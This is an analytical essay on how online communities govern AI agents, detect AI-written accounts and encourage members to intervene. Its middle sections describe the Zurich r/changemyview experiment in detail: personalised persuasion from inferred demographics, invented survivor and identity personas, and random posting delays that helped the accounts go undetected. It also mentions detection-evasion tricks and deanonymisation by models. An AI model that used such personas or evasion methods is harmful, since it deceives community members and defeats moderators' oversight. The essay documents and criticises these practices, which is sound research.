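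Open-source projects differ even more. The Linux man-pages project, which maintains reference documentation for Linux, forbids contributions created or derived with the help of AI tools, including tools that only check code or summarise text. Alex (2025) posted the policy to a mailing list for C++ programmers and invited them to copy it. A common middle position is to accept AI assistance as long as a person understands the contribution and takes responsibility for it. This lets contributors use a model to improve their English and gives maintainers somebody to question. It also excludes agents that submit code without anyone taking responsibility for it.

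Other communities make trust depend on a member's record. The draft LLVM policy asks new contributors to keep their changes small, so that maintainers lose less time on bad ones. An earlier policy at LessWrong, a discussion site, barred first-time writers from using any AI-generated text in their submissions. Established users could include some if they added significant value and vouched for everything they submitted.

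Reddit lets each subreddit decide what AI agents may do, so one may ban AI content, another may limit it and a third may contain little else. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (Mittal, Kasson and colleagues, 2026) includes r/Suboxone, a group about a medicine for opioid dependence that encourages members to disclose their use of AI. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 80 creative subreddits, including traditional art communities and others devoted to AI art. Between 2022 and 2025, their members mostly discussed how to use AI tools, and talk about ethics surged only around high-profile events. If rule-making follows the same pattern, many communities will not decide what agents may do until an agent has caused trouble.

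Each community can set rules that suit its purpose, but the differences make things harder for an operator whose agent visits many sites. Behavior that is welcome in one subreddit may break the rules of another, so an agent needs to check the local rules before it acts.

### Agreeing on a word

Members can also agree on a rule without agreeing on what it means. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two subreddits that became active on 30 January 2026. People in r/openclaw discussed how to set up and run agents with OpenClaw, a program that users install themselves, and people in r/moltbook discussed Moltbook, the site where agents talk to one another. The researchers collected 698 threads from the first week or so and used software to sort them into topics by which words appeared together. One analyst then assigned each topic to a theme.

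| Theme | r/openclaw | r/moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and oversight | 54.6% | 20.1% |
| Delegating tasks to agents | 34.6% | 0.9% |
| Reliability and risks in what agents do | 10.9% | 79.0% |

The mix of themes in r/openclaw and r/moltbook differed by 0.418, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Both communities talked about human control, but Shi and DiFranzo conclude that they meant different things by it. In r/openclaw, control meant permissions, spending limits and the ability to undo an agent's actions. In r/moltbook, it meant knowing who was really speaking, whether to trust them and who was responsible for what they posted.

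The figures support the first half of this conclusion better than the second. They show that the two groups discussed different subjects, as expected given the groups' purposes. The model also used only three topics, and the analyst labeled most of the r/moltbook discussion as reliability, not trust or legitimacy. The claim about meaning relies more on the researchers' reading of the threads and on separate models of each community.

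Suppose the radio forum adopts an ambiguous rule that every agent must be "under human control". One member may think an operator complies by limiting what the agent can do and checking its logs once a week. Another may expect a person to read every answer before it appears. Both voted for the rule, but they will disagree about whether the operator followed it when an agent first gives dangerous advice. The forum would do better to specify who must approve a post, how quickly the operator must answer a complaint and who can stop the agent.

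### When following the rules isn't enough

Even a precise rule may have been written for people rather than AI agents. Mittal and colleagues examined this problem in five subreddits for people recovering from opioid use. They compiled the norms for giving support from the communities' written rules, earlier research and the comments that members had voted up or down. They then had GPT-4 answer 17,341 posts from people seeking help and used a second language model to judge whether the answers followed the norms.

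About 85% of the answers avoided overloading the person with information, and 60% offered reassurance. But 35% violated the norm against telling people what to do, and 40% offered support that didn't match what the person needed. Experts who read the answers also found problems in some that followed the norms, such as validating a distressed person too much or too little.

The researchers generated these answers themselves with a model from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current agents behave or how often such replies appear in real forums. A better model might give fewer orders, but it still could not satisfy every norm in the way members intend. Recovery groups value advice from people who have been through withdrawal, and a model that writes as if it had done so follows the form of the norm but deceives the reader. On the radio forum, an agent might likewise claim to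 have repaired the same model of radio last winter.

### Judging conduct or identity

A community can respond to all this by judging contributors only by what they do. A false citation or a missing safety warning is a fault whether a person or an agent is responsible, and members can often show the fault without proving who is behind the account. Wikipedia's bot policy already takes this approach to disruptive mass editing. If rapid or large-scale edits cause errors that an attentive person would not make, the edits must stop, whether a bot or a human is making them. The policy of the EA Forum, a site for discussing how to do good effectively, also covers checking, with the example of a user who gathers statistics with a language model and makes no effort to verify them.

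Judging conduct also protects people from false accusations. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience reports being wrongly accused of adding AI-generated text to an article the editor had mostly written. The editor complained to two official bodies and says one dismissed the complaint summarily and the other rejected it without giving a reason. This is one side of a continuing dispute, but a rule about missing or false sources would at least have given both sides something to check.

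In practice, volunteers cannot check everything. If an editor needs ten minutes to verify an edit and its sources, an agent making five edits an hour, day and night, would create 20 hours of checking every day. A community that insists on finding a specific fault in each contribution will fall behind, even if most are bad. The case for faster deletion in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* is that bogus content is quick to generate, so editors need to be able to remove it just as quickly.

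This objection justifies some rules based on identity, especially a requirement that operators register their agents and take responsibility for them. It is a weaker argument for punishing people on suspicion. Wikipedia's presumption of removal is a reasonable compromise because editors must first establish a pattern, and anyone willing to check the text can restore it. Another is to cap the size or number of newcomers' contributions, which works even if nobody knows which accounts are agents. But the cap also slows down genuine newcomers, and it stops applying to an agent that behaves well for a month.

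## Whether members can recognise an AI agent

Members judging a suspicious account have to decide whether it is automated and whether what it does is harmful. On a radio forum, for example, anyone who knows about capacitors can see that an answer lacks a safety warning, and can correct it without finding out who wrote it. Telling whether an agent wrote it is much harder. Most people do little better than guessing, although practice helps. The best software has recently become very good at recognising AI text of several hundred words, but AI text doesn't prove that an agent runs the account. Members who look for agents will also accuse some people wrongly.

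### Harms that members can judge without knowing who is posting

Members can judge broken code, insults and scam links the same way they judge the missing safety warning. They need to know the subject and the community's standards, not how AI writes.

Other harms depend on deception about who is speaking. For example, an agent on a recovery forum might write as if it had been through withdrawal, and its post may look normal. An operator who runs ten accounts that agree with one another misleads readers in a similar way. Enforcing a ban on undisclosed agents also requires recognising them, because disclosure labels identify only the agents whose operators choose to label them.

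### Four months on r/changemyview

The best-known deception of this kind took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost 4 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated arguments there without telling the members or moderators.

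*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes software that assigned each new post at random to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. The chosen reply appeared after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

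The accounts posted 1,783 comments over the four months and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers left out posts that users had since deleted and analysed the remaining 478. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary comments.

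Several accounts invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Readers could not check these claims from the comments alone.

The draft reports that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. The moderators found out only because the researchers wrote to them after collecting the data. In late April 2025, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told the community about the experiment in *META* and listed 13 accounts that were still active. The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal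 warning. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks. It was reported by the people who ran the experiment, who could not know about private suspicions. Members may also have hesitated to accuse somebody in public because of the community's Rule 3. In their announcement, the moderators had to reassure people that discussing these fake accounts would not break that rule.

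Reddit was better than its users at recognising the AI accounts. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the company had already removed some of them for breaking its terms of service, and that its chief legal officer said it had detected many of them. But Reddit did not know that they belonged to an experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A platform can see information that members can't, such as the network addresses an account logs in from.

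A researcher reviewed every comment from these accounts before it appeared, so they were not fully autonomous agents. The review was meant to stop harmful content, but the researcher could also discard anything that would have given the accounts away. An unsupervised agent might make more revealing mistakes, although current models write better than the 2024 models used in the experiment. The case shows that a large and argumentative community can fail to expose supervised AI accounts for months, but we can't infer from it how often members would catch an agent working alone.

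### How well people recognise AI writing

Controlled tests suggest that the members of r/changemyview were not unusually careless. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one real and one generated by a model, and asked them to pick the real one. The 203 participants who passed attention checks were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama 3 70B, which may have learned more from informal online talk.

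The task was in one respect easier than spotting an AI agent on a real forum, because participants were told that one discussion in each pair was artificial. Longer discussions did not reliably help. Participants did best with eight comments and fell back to roughly chance at sixteen, perhaps because they lost concentration.

Practice with language models makes people much better at recognising AI writing. Wikipedia's volunteer-written guide to signs of AI writing cites a 2025 preprint in which heavy users of language models correctly classified about 90% of articles, while people who rarely used them did only slightly better than chance. A community's best detectors may therefore be the members who use AI most, including some who see nothing wrong with it.

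The guide lists patterns that experienced editors have learned to recognise. AI text often inflates the importance of its subject, such as by calling a statistics office's founding a pivotal moment, lists the media outlets that have mentioned a person instead of reporting what they wrote, and drifts into the tone of a travel brochure. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* adds clues from an article's history. Other editors may have repeatedly corrected facts that didn't match the sources without realising why, and the original edit may contain chatbot remarks that someone later removed.

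Each of these signs can mislead.

| Sign | Who relies on it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, polite tone without sarcasm or humour | The most accurate participants in Bouleimen and colleagues' test | Many careful people write this way, and an operator can ask for a ruder style |
| Inflated importance and promotional phrases | Wikipedia editors | Press releases and fan writing have the same faults |
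| Chatbot remarks or the wrong formatting code | Wikipedia editors | They suggest that somebody used a chatbot, not that an agent runs the account |
| Sources that don't exist | Wikipedia editors | People also get references wrong, though the fault needs fixing either way |
| Answers at all hours, within minutes | The suspicious member of the radio forum | Some people sleep badly, and software can add delays |

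Signs also go out of date. The cleanup guide associates heavy use of "delve" with text from 2023 and early 2024, so an editor who still searches for that word will miss newer text. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the guide advises looking for a combination of signs before reaching a conclusion. The guide also warns editors not to treat the signs as the problem itself. An editor who deletes the clichés but leaves a false claim makes the AI text harder to find without making the article more accurate.

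Moderators work in much the same way. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) reports that a 2025 study of Reddit by Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman found that moderators often lacked reliable tools and relied on rules of thumb and slow manual review.

### A community that tests itself

Elmas's own study concerns r/RealOrAI, a subreddit whose members judge whether pictures, videos and recordings are real. Unusually, some of the answers are known, because a member who knows whether an item is real can post it as a challenge and send the answer privately to the community's bot. Other members discuss the item for 12 hours. The bot then publishes a score for how strongly the thread leans towards AI, followed by the answer.

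Between May 2025 and April 2026, 285 challenges had both a score and a verified answer. The community was right about 72.3% of them. Always answering "real" would have been right 58% of the time, so the discussion was worth something, but the mistakes leaned heavily one way:

| | Community said AI | Community said real |
|---|---|---|
| AI items (119) | 95 | 24 |
| Real items (166) | 55 | 111 |

Members missed 20.2% of the AI items and wrongly flagged 33.1% of the real ones. Photographs were especially difficult and accounted for 34 of the 55 false positives.

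The odds that the community would call a real item AI also rose by about 16% a month over the year. Its record on AI items seemed to improve at a similar rate, so overall accuracy did not change significantly. Members apparently became more willing to answer "AI" without getting better at telling the difference. Elmas can't say why, but image generators may have improved, members may have grown warier, or people may have posted different material.

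The study is indirect evidence about AI agents because it tests images and video, which contain clues such as impossible shadows and badly drawn hands that a forum comment lacks. The items were also puzzles that people chose because they were hard, and only about a third of all challenges had the data Elmas needed. But the study is rare evidence of what happens when a whole community tries to recognise AI together.

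### What pooling judgments added

Asking more people helps when they make different mistakes, but it can make matters worse when they make the same one. If 11 members judge a photograph independently and each has a 40% chance of wrongly calling it AI-generated, the majority will be wrong about 25% of the time. If the photograph looks odd enough to raise each member's chance of error to 60%, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time.

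Something similar seems to have happened on r/RealOrAI. Individual comments that gave a reason for their verdict were right 66% of the time. A majority vote among such comments did no better, at 64%, while the bot's score, which took in the whole thread, was right on 72% of the same items. The majority was right on only 45% of the 20 items with exactly three such comments, mostly because two suspicious members could outvote one who correctly believed the item was real. It was right on 85% of the 27 items with four or more. Both figures are rough because the samples are small.

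Discussion can also bring out decisive evidence that only one person has found. Tracing an item to its source, for example through a reverse image search, was reported in 3.9% of individual comments, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions mentioned such evidence. A link to the original photograph can settle an argument that many opinions about the lighting would not. A convincing but false link could also settle it, wrongly, and later commenters may follow earlier ones.

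The method only partly works for text, because a comment about a radio, for example, has no original for members to find. They can instead check its citations, compare it with the account's other posts or ask a question that someone who had repaired that radio could answer. Expertise also helped on r/RealOrAI, often by suggesting that an item was real, since a nurse or horse owner may know that an odd-looking detail is normal. Of the comments that drew on personal knowledge of the subject, 35% concluded that the item was AI, compared with 53% of all comments.

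### When most posts are human

The share of accusations that are correct depends on both how common AI content is and how accurate the judges are. AI items made up 42% of the verified challenges on r/RealOrAI, but the share may be far lower in ordinary communities. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) examined 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024 and found little machine-generated text overall, with peaks of up to 9% in some communities and months. Its estimate was deliberately conservative and is now old, so the share may well be higher today.

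Suppose that 5% of items are AI and members judge them as accurately as r/RealOrAI did. Of 1,000 items, 50 are AI and members catch 40 of them. The other 950 are real, but members wrongly flag about 315. They therefore make about 355 accusations, of which only 40, or 11%, are right. The general formula is:

*share of accusations that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)*

Here *p* is the share of items that are AI, *c* is the share of AI items members catch, and *f* is the share of real items they wrongly flag. At r/RealOrAI's error rates, most accusations are right only if at least 29% of items are AI.

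A real forum would probably do better than 11%, because most human posts raise no suspicion and most members look closely only at the few that seem odd, where AI may be more common. But even experienced people can overlook how much the share of false accusations depends on how common AI is. Wikipedia's guide tells expert users that if they are right 90% of the time and tag ten pages as AI, they have probably made one false accusation. That is true if about half the pages they examine are AI. If only 5% are, and they make mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of page, about seven of the ten tags will be wrong.

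### What software can now do

A low rate of false alarms matters most when AI is rare, and software now raises far fewer of them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose language models a document and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. It matched Pangram, a specialised detector. On a smaller sample, accuracy at telling who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

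Using the same assumption that 5% of items are AI, these error rates give very different results:

| Judge | AI caught | Human work wrongly flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI's members, on images and video | 79.8% | 33.1% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, on benchmark texts | 97% | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| The same, with its apparent false-alarm rate on recent news | 97% | 0.5% | 91% |
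| The same, with the highest such rate among the models tested | 97% | 5% | 51% |

The news figures may be too pessimistic, since some of the articles that the models flagged could have been AI-generated. Either way, a volunteer can now get a better verdict from a language model than from most fellow members. The cheapest option that Desai and colleagues priced was under three cents a document, and the models quote the passages behind their verdict, so a member can check the reasoning. Volunteers who write Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, increasingly cite AI analyses as evidence that an image is synthetic, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

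Both Wikipedia guides advise against relying on detectors alone, mainly because detectors make errors. The new results weaken that reason for long English texts. They are weaker evidence about short comments, since the documents averaged 751 words. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) studied schoolchildren trying to spot AI players in a live group game. Language models that judged the game's chat did much worse than the human players. The best model scored 0.684 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and labelling everyone human would have scored 0.651. The models were small or older, so current ones may do better, but a few lines of chat also contain less evidence than a long text.

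A more basic problem is that a detector judges text, while members want to know whether an agent runs the account. A person may write an answer and ask a model to improve the English, which many communities allow. In Desai and colleagues' sample, Gemini 4 Carbon attributed the prose to AI in 79% of cases where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the words. Those attributions were correct, but a forum that took them as proof of an agent would wrongly accuse many of its members. The model also correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 98% of these cases, so members should ask it about both the prose and the ideas. But neither answer would distinguish an agent from a person who pastes in a chatbot's reply unchanged.

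An account's whole record offers more evidence than one post. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes software that runs AI-text detectors on everything a Twitter user has posted, then calculates the average score, the spread, the extremes and the share of posts above a threshold. It combines these with other information about the account. A member can do something similar by reading an account's past answers. Sixty stiff answers in the same style, posted day and night within two minutes of each question, are hard to explain unless an AI agent wrote them. An operator who expects this can add random delays, as the Zurich researchers did.

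Checking people this way also threatens their privacy. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, and 69% for the most active users. Someone who discusses an addiction from a second account could lose their anonymity if a suspicious member asked a model who wrote the post.

### People wrongly accused

In May 2026, people accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared of misconduct, as Desai and colleagues recount. A forum member who is falsely accused is unlikely to get an investigation or a public correction. The Wikipedia editor who complained of a false accusation reports that the complaint achieved nothing.

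Some people are probably more likely than others to be mistaken for AI agents. Good judges in Bouleimen and colleagues' test used signs such as a formal tone, careful politeness and long explanations, but many people who learned English at school also write this way, as do others by habit. Reviewers may also be influenced by who the writer appears to be. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which the demographic identity shown on fake LinkedIn profiles significantly biased the people reviewing them.

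Suspicion can also damage a community even when nobody has been formally accused. Wikipedia's guide notes that writers may change their style to avoid accusations. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that, after the Zurich disclosure, the Cornell researcher Sara Gilbert asked whether people on r/changemyview would still trust that they were not talking to bots. If invented stories of abuse lead members to doubt every moving story, real survivors will find it harder to be believed.

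In 2015 residents of Oakland, California, complained of a similar problem on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, where members were reporting Black people as suspicious for ordinary behaviour such as walking down a street. The following year Nextdoor redesigned its form for crime and safety posts. The new form prompted members to describe what the person was doing, and anyone who mentioned race also had to give other details, such as clothing. By the company's own count, racial profiling in these posts fell by about 75%, though that figure doesn't show whether members' suspicions changed.

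The comparison is imperfect because racial profiling can bring armed police to someone's door, and race is no evidence of wrongdoing, whereas running an undisclosed agent may itself break a community's rules. But forum members can also report somebody for what they seem to be instead of what they did, which is the mistake the redesign addressed. However many reports it requires before acting, the radio forum could ask anyone who reports a suspected agent to identify specific evidence, such as dangerous advice, a false source or a leftover chatbot remark. This should protect some people who write formally from false accusations, but it would do little against accounts like those on r/changemyview, whose comments gave members nothing so specific to report.

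## When members who notice a problem step in

A member who spots a bad answer may still leave the correction to the hundreds of other people who can see it. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that people behave this way. But a larger crowd also contains more people who might act, and in recordings of real street conflicts, somebody usually stepped in. It's uncertain how far either finding applies to AI agents, because nearly all the evidence concerns human offenders.

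### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what seemed to be another participant having an epileptic seizure. Some students believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people were listening out of sight. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% responded to the calls for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students also responded more slowly when they thought others were listening.

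Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. The students could not see the other listeners, so they could not have taken anyone's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A forum member may also feel less responsible, and because she can see that nobody else has objected, she may doubt that there is a problem.

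The 31% is each listener's chance of helping. If five listeners each have that chance and decide independently, the victim's chance of getting help from at least one of them is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, almost the same as the 85% with a lone listener.

### What street cameras recorded

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues analysed surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. They counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, for example by standing between the people in conflict, pulling an aggressor away or tending to someone who was hurt. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened.

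Help was also more likely in larger crowds. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.10, with a plausible range from 1.03 to 1.18. At 1.10, ten more bystanders would multiply the odds by 2.6, raising an 80% chance of help to 91%. The likelihood of help did not differ significantly among the three cities, although people generally consider central Cape Town less safe than the other two.

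Other methods have produced very different rates. One study of police files found that bystanders tried to mediate in 11% of assaults, and another found some intervention in 74%. Observers in bars recorded calming interventions in 26% to 40% of incidents. Philpot and colleagues plausibly argue that files and note-taking miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. Their own figure may be too low because the footage had no sound, so it left out people who only shouted at the fighters to stop. But the cameras covered city-centre districts full of bars, where alcohol may have made bystanders bolder. The findings may not hold for residential streets like those in the Chicago study, let alone for websites.

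A street fight is also much easier to notice than a missing safety warning. Philpot and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which the bystander effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. The capacitor answer is dangerous, but only someone familiar with capacitors could recognize that.

### Reluctant individuals, helpful groups

The experiment and the footage are compatible because the experiment measured how one person behaves, while the footage showed whether anyone in a group helped. A larger crowd can make each person less likely to act while making it more likely that someone does.

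Suppose that 200 people read the capacitor answer. Each has a 5% chance of noticing that the warning is missing, and each reader who notices has a 5% chance of doing something about it. Any one reader therefore has a 0.25% chance of noticing and acting. The chance that at least one reader acts is:

*1 − (1 − n × a)^N = 1 − 0.9975^200 ≈ 39%*

Here *N* is the number of readers, *n* is the chance that a reader notices, and *a* is the chance that a reader who has noticed acts. Doubling *N* can raise the result, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much *a* falls.

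| Readers | Chance that each notices | Chance that each who notices acts | Chance that anyone acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 5% | 39% |
| 400 | 5% | 5% | 63% |
| 400 | 5% | 2.5% | 39% |
| 400 | 5% | 1% | 18% |

With probabilities this low, the result depends almost entirely on *N* × *n* × *a*. A bigger audience therefore helps unless members' willingness to speak up falls by at least the same factor. Doubling the number of members who can recognise a dangerous answer would help as much as doubling their willingness to speak up.

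The formula holds only if readers decide independently, which real people don't. If the 200 readers formed 20 groups of ten, and everyone in a group always did the same thing, the chance that anyone acted would fall from 39% to about 5%. The camera footage suggests that bystanders influence each other, though probably much less than this. About 23% of the bystanders intervened. If 16 people each had a 23% chance of intervening and decided independently, somebody would step in about 98% of the time, compared with the 90.9% that Philpot and colleagues observed. Part of the gap is because some crowds were small.

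The calculation also leaves out time. If readers arrive one by one, there is only a 5% chance that any of the first 20 will step in. The beginner who asked the question is probably one of those 20, and may have opened the radio before anyone objects.

### What people say they do online

Costello, Hawdon and Cross (2017), in *Virtually Standing Up or Standing By?*, surveyed 647 Americans aged 15 to 36 about what they did when people on social networks were mean or offensive. About 28% never told the offender to stop, and 10% frequently did. Respondents were somewhat more willing to defend the person or group under attack, which 20% never did and 14% did frequently.

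Respondents who often saw other people step in were more likely to do so themselves. Each extra point on a four-point scale of seeing others intervene was associated with 2.18 times the odds of reporting more frequent intervention. If one person had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of intervention, someone a point higher on the scale would have a chance of about 69%. In Costello and colleagues' 2023 study of 958 people aged 18 to 26, the corresponding odds ratio was 2.83.

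Both studies call this measure collective efficacy, but the Chicago researchers meant something different by the term. The surveys measured how often respondents had seen others defend a victim or tell an offender to stop, not whether they trusted anyone. A separate question about feeling close to an online community is nearer to trust, and its link with intervening was weaker. Each extra point of closeness multiplied the odds of intervening by 1.23 in the first survey and 1.17 in the second.

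The surveys also don't show that one person's example causes another to act. The same respondents described both their own behaviour and other people's, in answer to nearly identical questions. People who often intervene may be better at remembering when others do, or may visit sites where arguments are common. The second survey adjusted for how often respondents saw and suffered online hate, so exposure to hostile sites is less likely to be the whole explanation.

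The 2023 study also tested whether people who often see site administrators delete abuse are less likely to step in themselves. Costello and colleagues expected this, but they found no significant relationship. Visible enforcement by moderators may do little to discourage members from acting, though the administrators in the survey worked for large platforms rather than small communities.

### Reporting quietly or objecting in public

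Experiments on simulated social networks measure people's behavior directly, without relying on their memories of it. A Cornell University announcement on Newswise describes one by Dominic DiFranzo and colleagues, who built a site for sharing pictures of food and exposed nearly 300 participants to four bullying messages. Some participants saw the size of their audience and were notified that other users could tell when they had read a post. These participants were more likely to flag the bullying because they felt more accountable and personally responsible. The announcement does not give the size of the effect.

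Flagging is private and takes little skill, and it seems easier to encourage than public objections. *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*, a 2026 paper by Qin, Cheng and colleagues, reviews earlier work and concludes that cues about empathy or responsibility have encouraged reporting more than confronting bullies or supporting victims in public.

*Not All Interventions are Made Equal* (2025) found a similar split. Its 206 participants spent 15 minutes on a supposed new social network and saw four instances of harassment. The researchers varied the site's community guidelines and pop-up messages to change how responsible and how capable of helping participants felt. Those led to feel responsible but not especially capable were the most likely to intervene, but only in private, such as by direct message. The researchers suggest that people take more responsibility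 when a site doesn't offer clear guidelines and reminders. This conflicts with the idea that clear rules make members more willing to step in, although one short simulation is not strong evidence against it.

Davidovic, Talbot and colleagues, in *To intervene or not to intervene*, held eight focus groups with 67 British adults aged 18 to 25 about why they do or don't step in when they see harassment. Participants said they were reluctant to act unless the harassment was obvious and severe and they knew the victim well. They preferred to report the abuse or comfort the victim privately, partly because they feared becoming targets themselves. But they found reporting "empty" because they seldom learned what happened next.

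Until a moderator acts, a private report does not warn the next beginner who reads the capacitor answer. Other members also never see the report, so they can't follow the reporter's example, as the surveys suggest they might. The radio forum could reduce this problem by publicly noting when a member's report has led to a correction, without naming the member.

Asking a particular person may also help. Davidovic and colleagues cite a study of 400 online chat groups in which requests for help drew more responses when they addressed somebody by name rather than the whole group. A forum could likewise assign a named volunteer to check each new account's first answers. The volunteer would then have no reason to assume that someone else was checking them.

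How a member phrases a public objection affects whether others support it. In *Standing up to problematic content on social media*, Zhao, Bazarova and colleagues showed people seven kinds of objection to misinformation, harassment and hate speech. Audiences approved of appeals to the offender's conscience or reasoning, and were most likely to vote down objections that attacked the offender's reputation or hinted at violence. They preferred the milder objections even when the offence was severe. By analogy, a member who calmly explains why the capacitor needs discharging should get more support than one who calls the account a menace.

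### Software that answers insults

Software can also step in when someone posts an insult. Hemphill and colleagues tested this on Reddit with seven styles of automated reply, from apologies to joke images. People who received no reply posted an average of 1.14 insults in the next week. The average was slightly higher for every style of reply, at 1.17 to 1.28. The researchers write in their abstract that such replies can effectively reduce the rate of insults, but their largely negative results don't support a claim that strong.

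The more favourable result, for frequent offenders, comes from a model that accounted for people's previous behaviour. In that model, a reply helped only if insults had made up more than about 5% of a person's comments in the previous month. However, the share of insults among frequent offenders' comments did not fall. Hemphill and colleagues suggest that these people may have become less active without becoming more polite, though the researchers found no overall difference in the number of comments.

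They also recommend replies that express appreciation, such as thanking people for discussing opposing views while asking them to stay friendly. The evidence for this is weak. Only 269 people received such a reply, and they were, if anything, more likely to post at least one more insult. The researchers had not designed the trial to test individual styles, and they followed people for only a week.

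A community that uses bots to challenge AI agents would also need to decide whether the bots should identify themselves. Hemphill's team wrote ordinary comments by hand from the accounts that posted the automated replies, to give each account a believable history. They avoided communities that explicitly banned bots. A forum that bans undisclosed agents would contradict its own rule if it used undisclosed bots to enforce it.

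### AI help for human bystanders

Another approach lets a person decide whether to step in and uses AI to word the reply. Qin and colleagues built a tool that lets a bystander choose an emoji, such as an angry face or a hug, and then uses a language model to write a reply that fits the conversation. They recruited 90 people who said they normally ignored online bullying or responded only indirectly, for example by reporting it, and gave half of them access to the tool. Each participant spent about ten minutes on a simulated network with nine posts, each followed by several friendly or neutral comments and one bullying comment.

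| Average per participant | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies supporting a victim | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Public replies confronting a bully | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Confidence in defending others (out of 7) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Sense of knowing how to help (out of 7) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety about stepping in (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Feeling of personal responsibility (out of 7) | 4.5 | 4.1 |

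All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in personal responsibility. So people can become much more active without feeling significantly more responsible, if acting takes less effort and skill. On technical forums, a member may know that an answer is wrong but find it tedious to write yet another polite correction. A tool could draft the warning about the capacitor for her to check and post.

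The effect may not stay this large. Participants had just received instructions for a new tool and had only ten minutes to try it, so some may have used it out of curiosity. The bullies and victims were fictional, so the experiment could not show whether the replies would have stopped a real bully or comforted a real victim. Some participants found the generated replies generic or insincere, and one thought bland objections might encourage bullies. Even so, people who used the tool posted about 70% of its replies unchanged.

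On a forum that restricts machine-written text, such a tool could break the rules that members were using it to defend. It could also make objections so easy to write that newcomers receive ten for one mistake. In *Social Media Co-pilot*, Zou, Yang and colleagues explored a chatbot that would teach teenagers, as they encountered bullying, how to stand up for others. Teaching might avoid some of these problems, but they held design sessions with teenagers and educators and did not test whether the chatbot changes behaviour.

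### When the offender is an AI agent

Few studies have looked directly at how bystanders respond to a misbehaving AI agent or robot. The street cameras recorded people, the surveys were about people, and the bullies on the simulated networks were fictional users. Any more specific claim about agents is an inference, and the differences between agents and people could make bystanders either more or less likely to step in.

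Members may intervene less when an agent misbehaves, in part because its misconduct often has no obvious victim. Participants in the focus groups felt detached from harassment partly because they could not see the person it hurt. In the 2017 survey, people who found hateful material more disturbing were readier to intervene, with the odds rising by 1.54 for each point on a five-point scale. A polite answer that omits a safety warning disturbs hardly anyone, and the beginner it endangers may never post again. Members who have followed an agent's bad advice may be more willing to intervene, since people who had been targets of online hate had nearly three times the odds of defending others.

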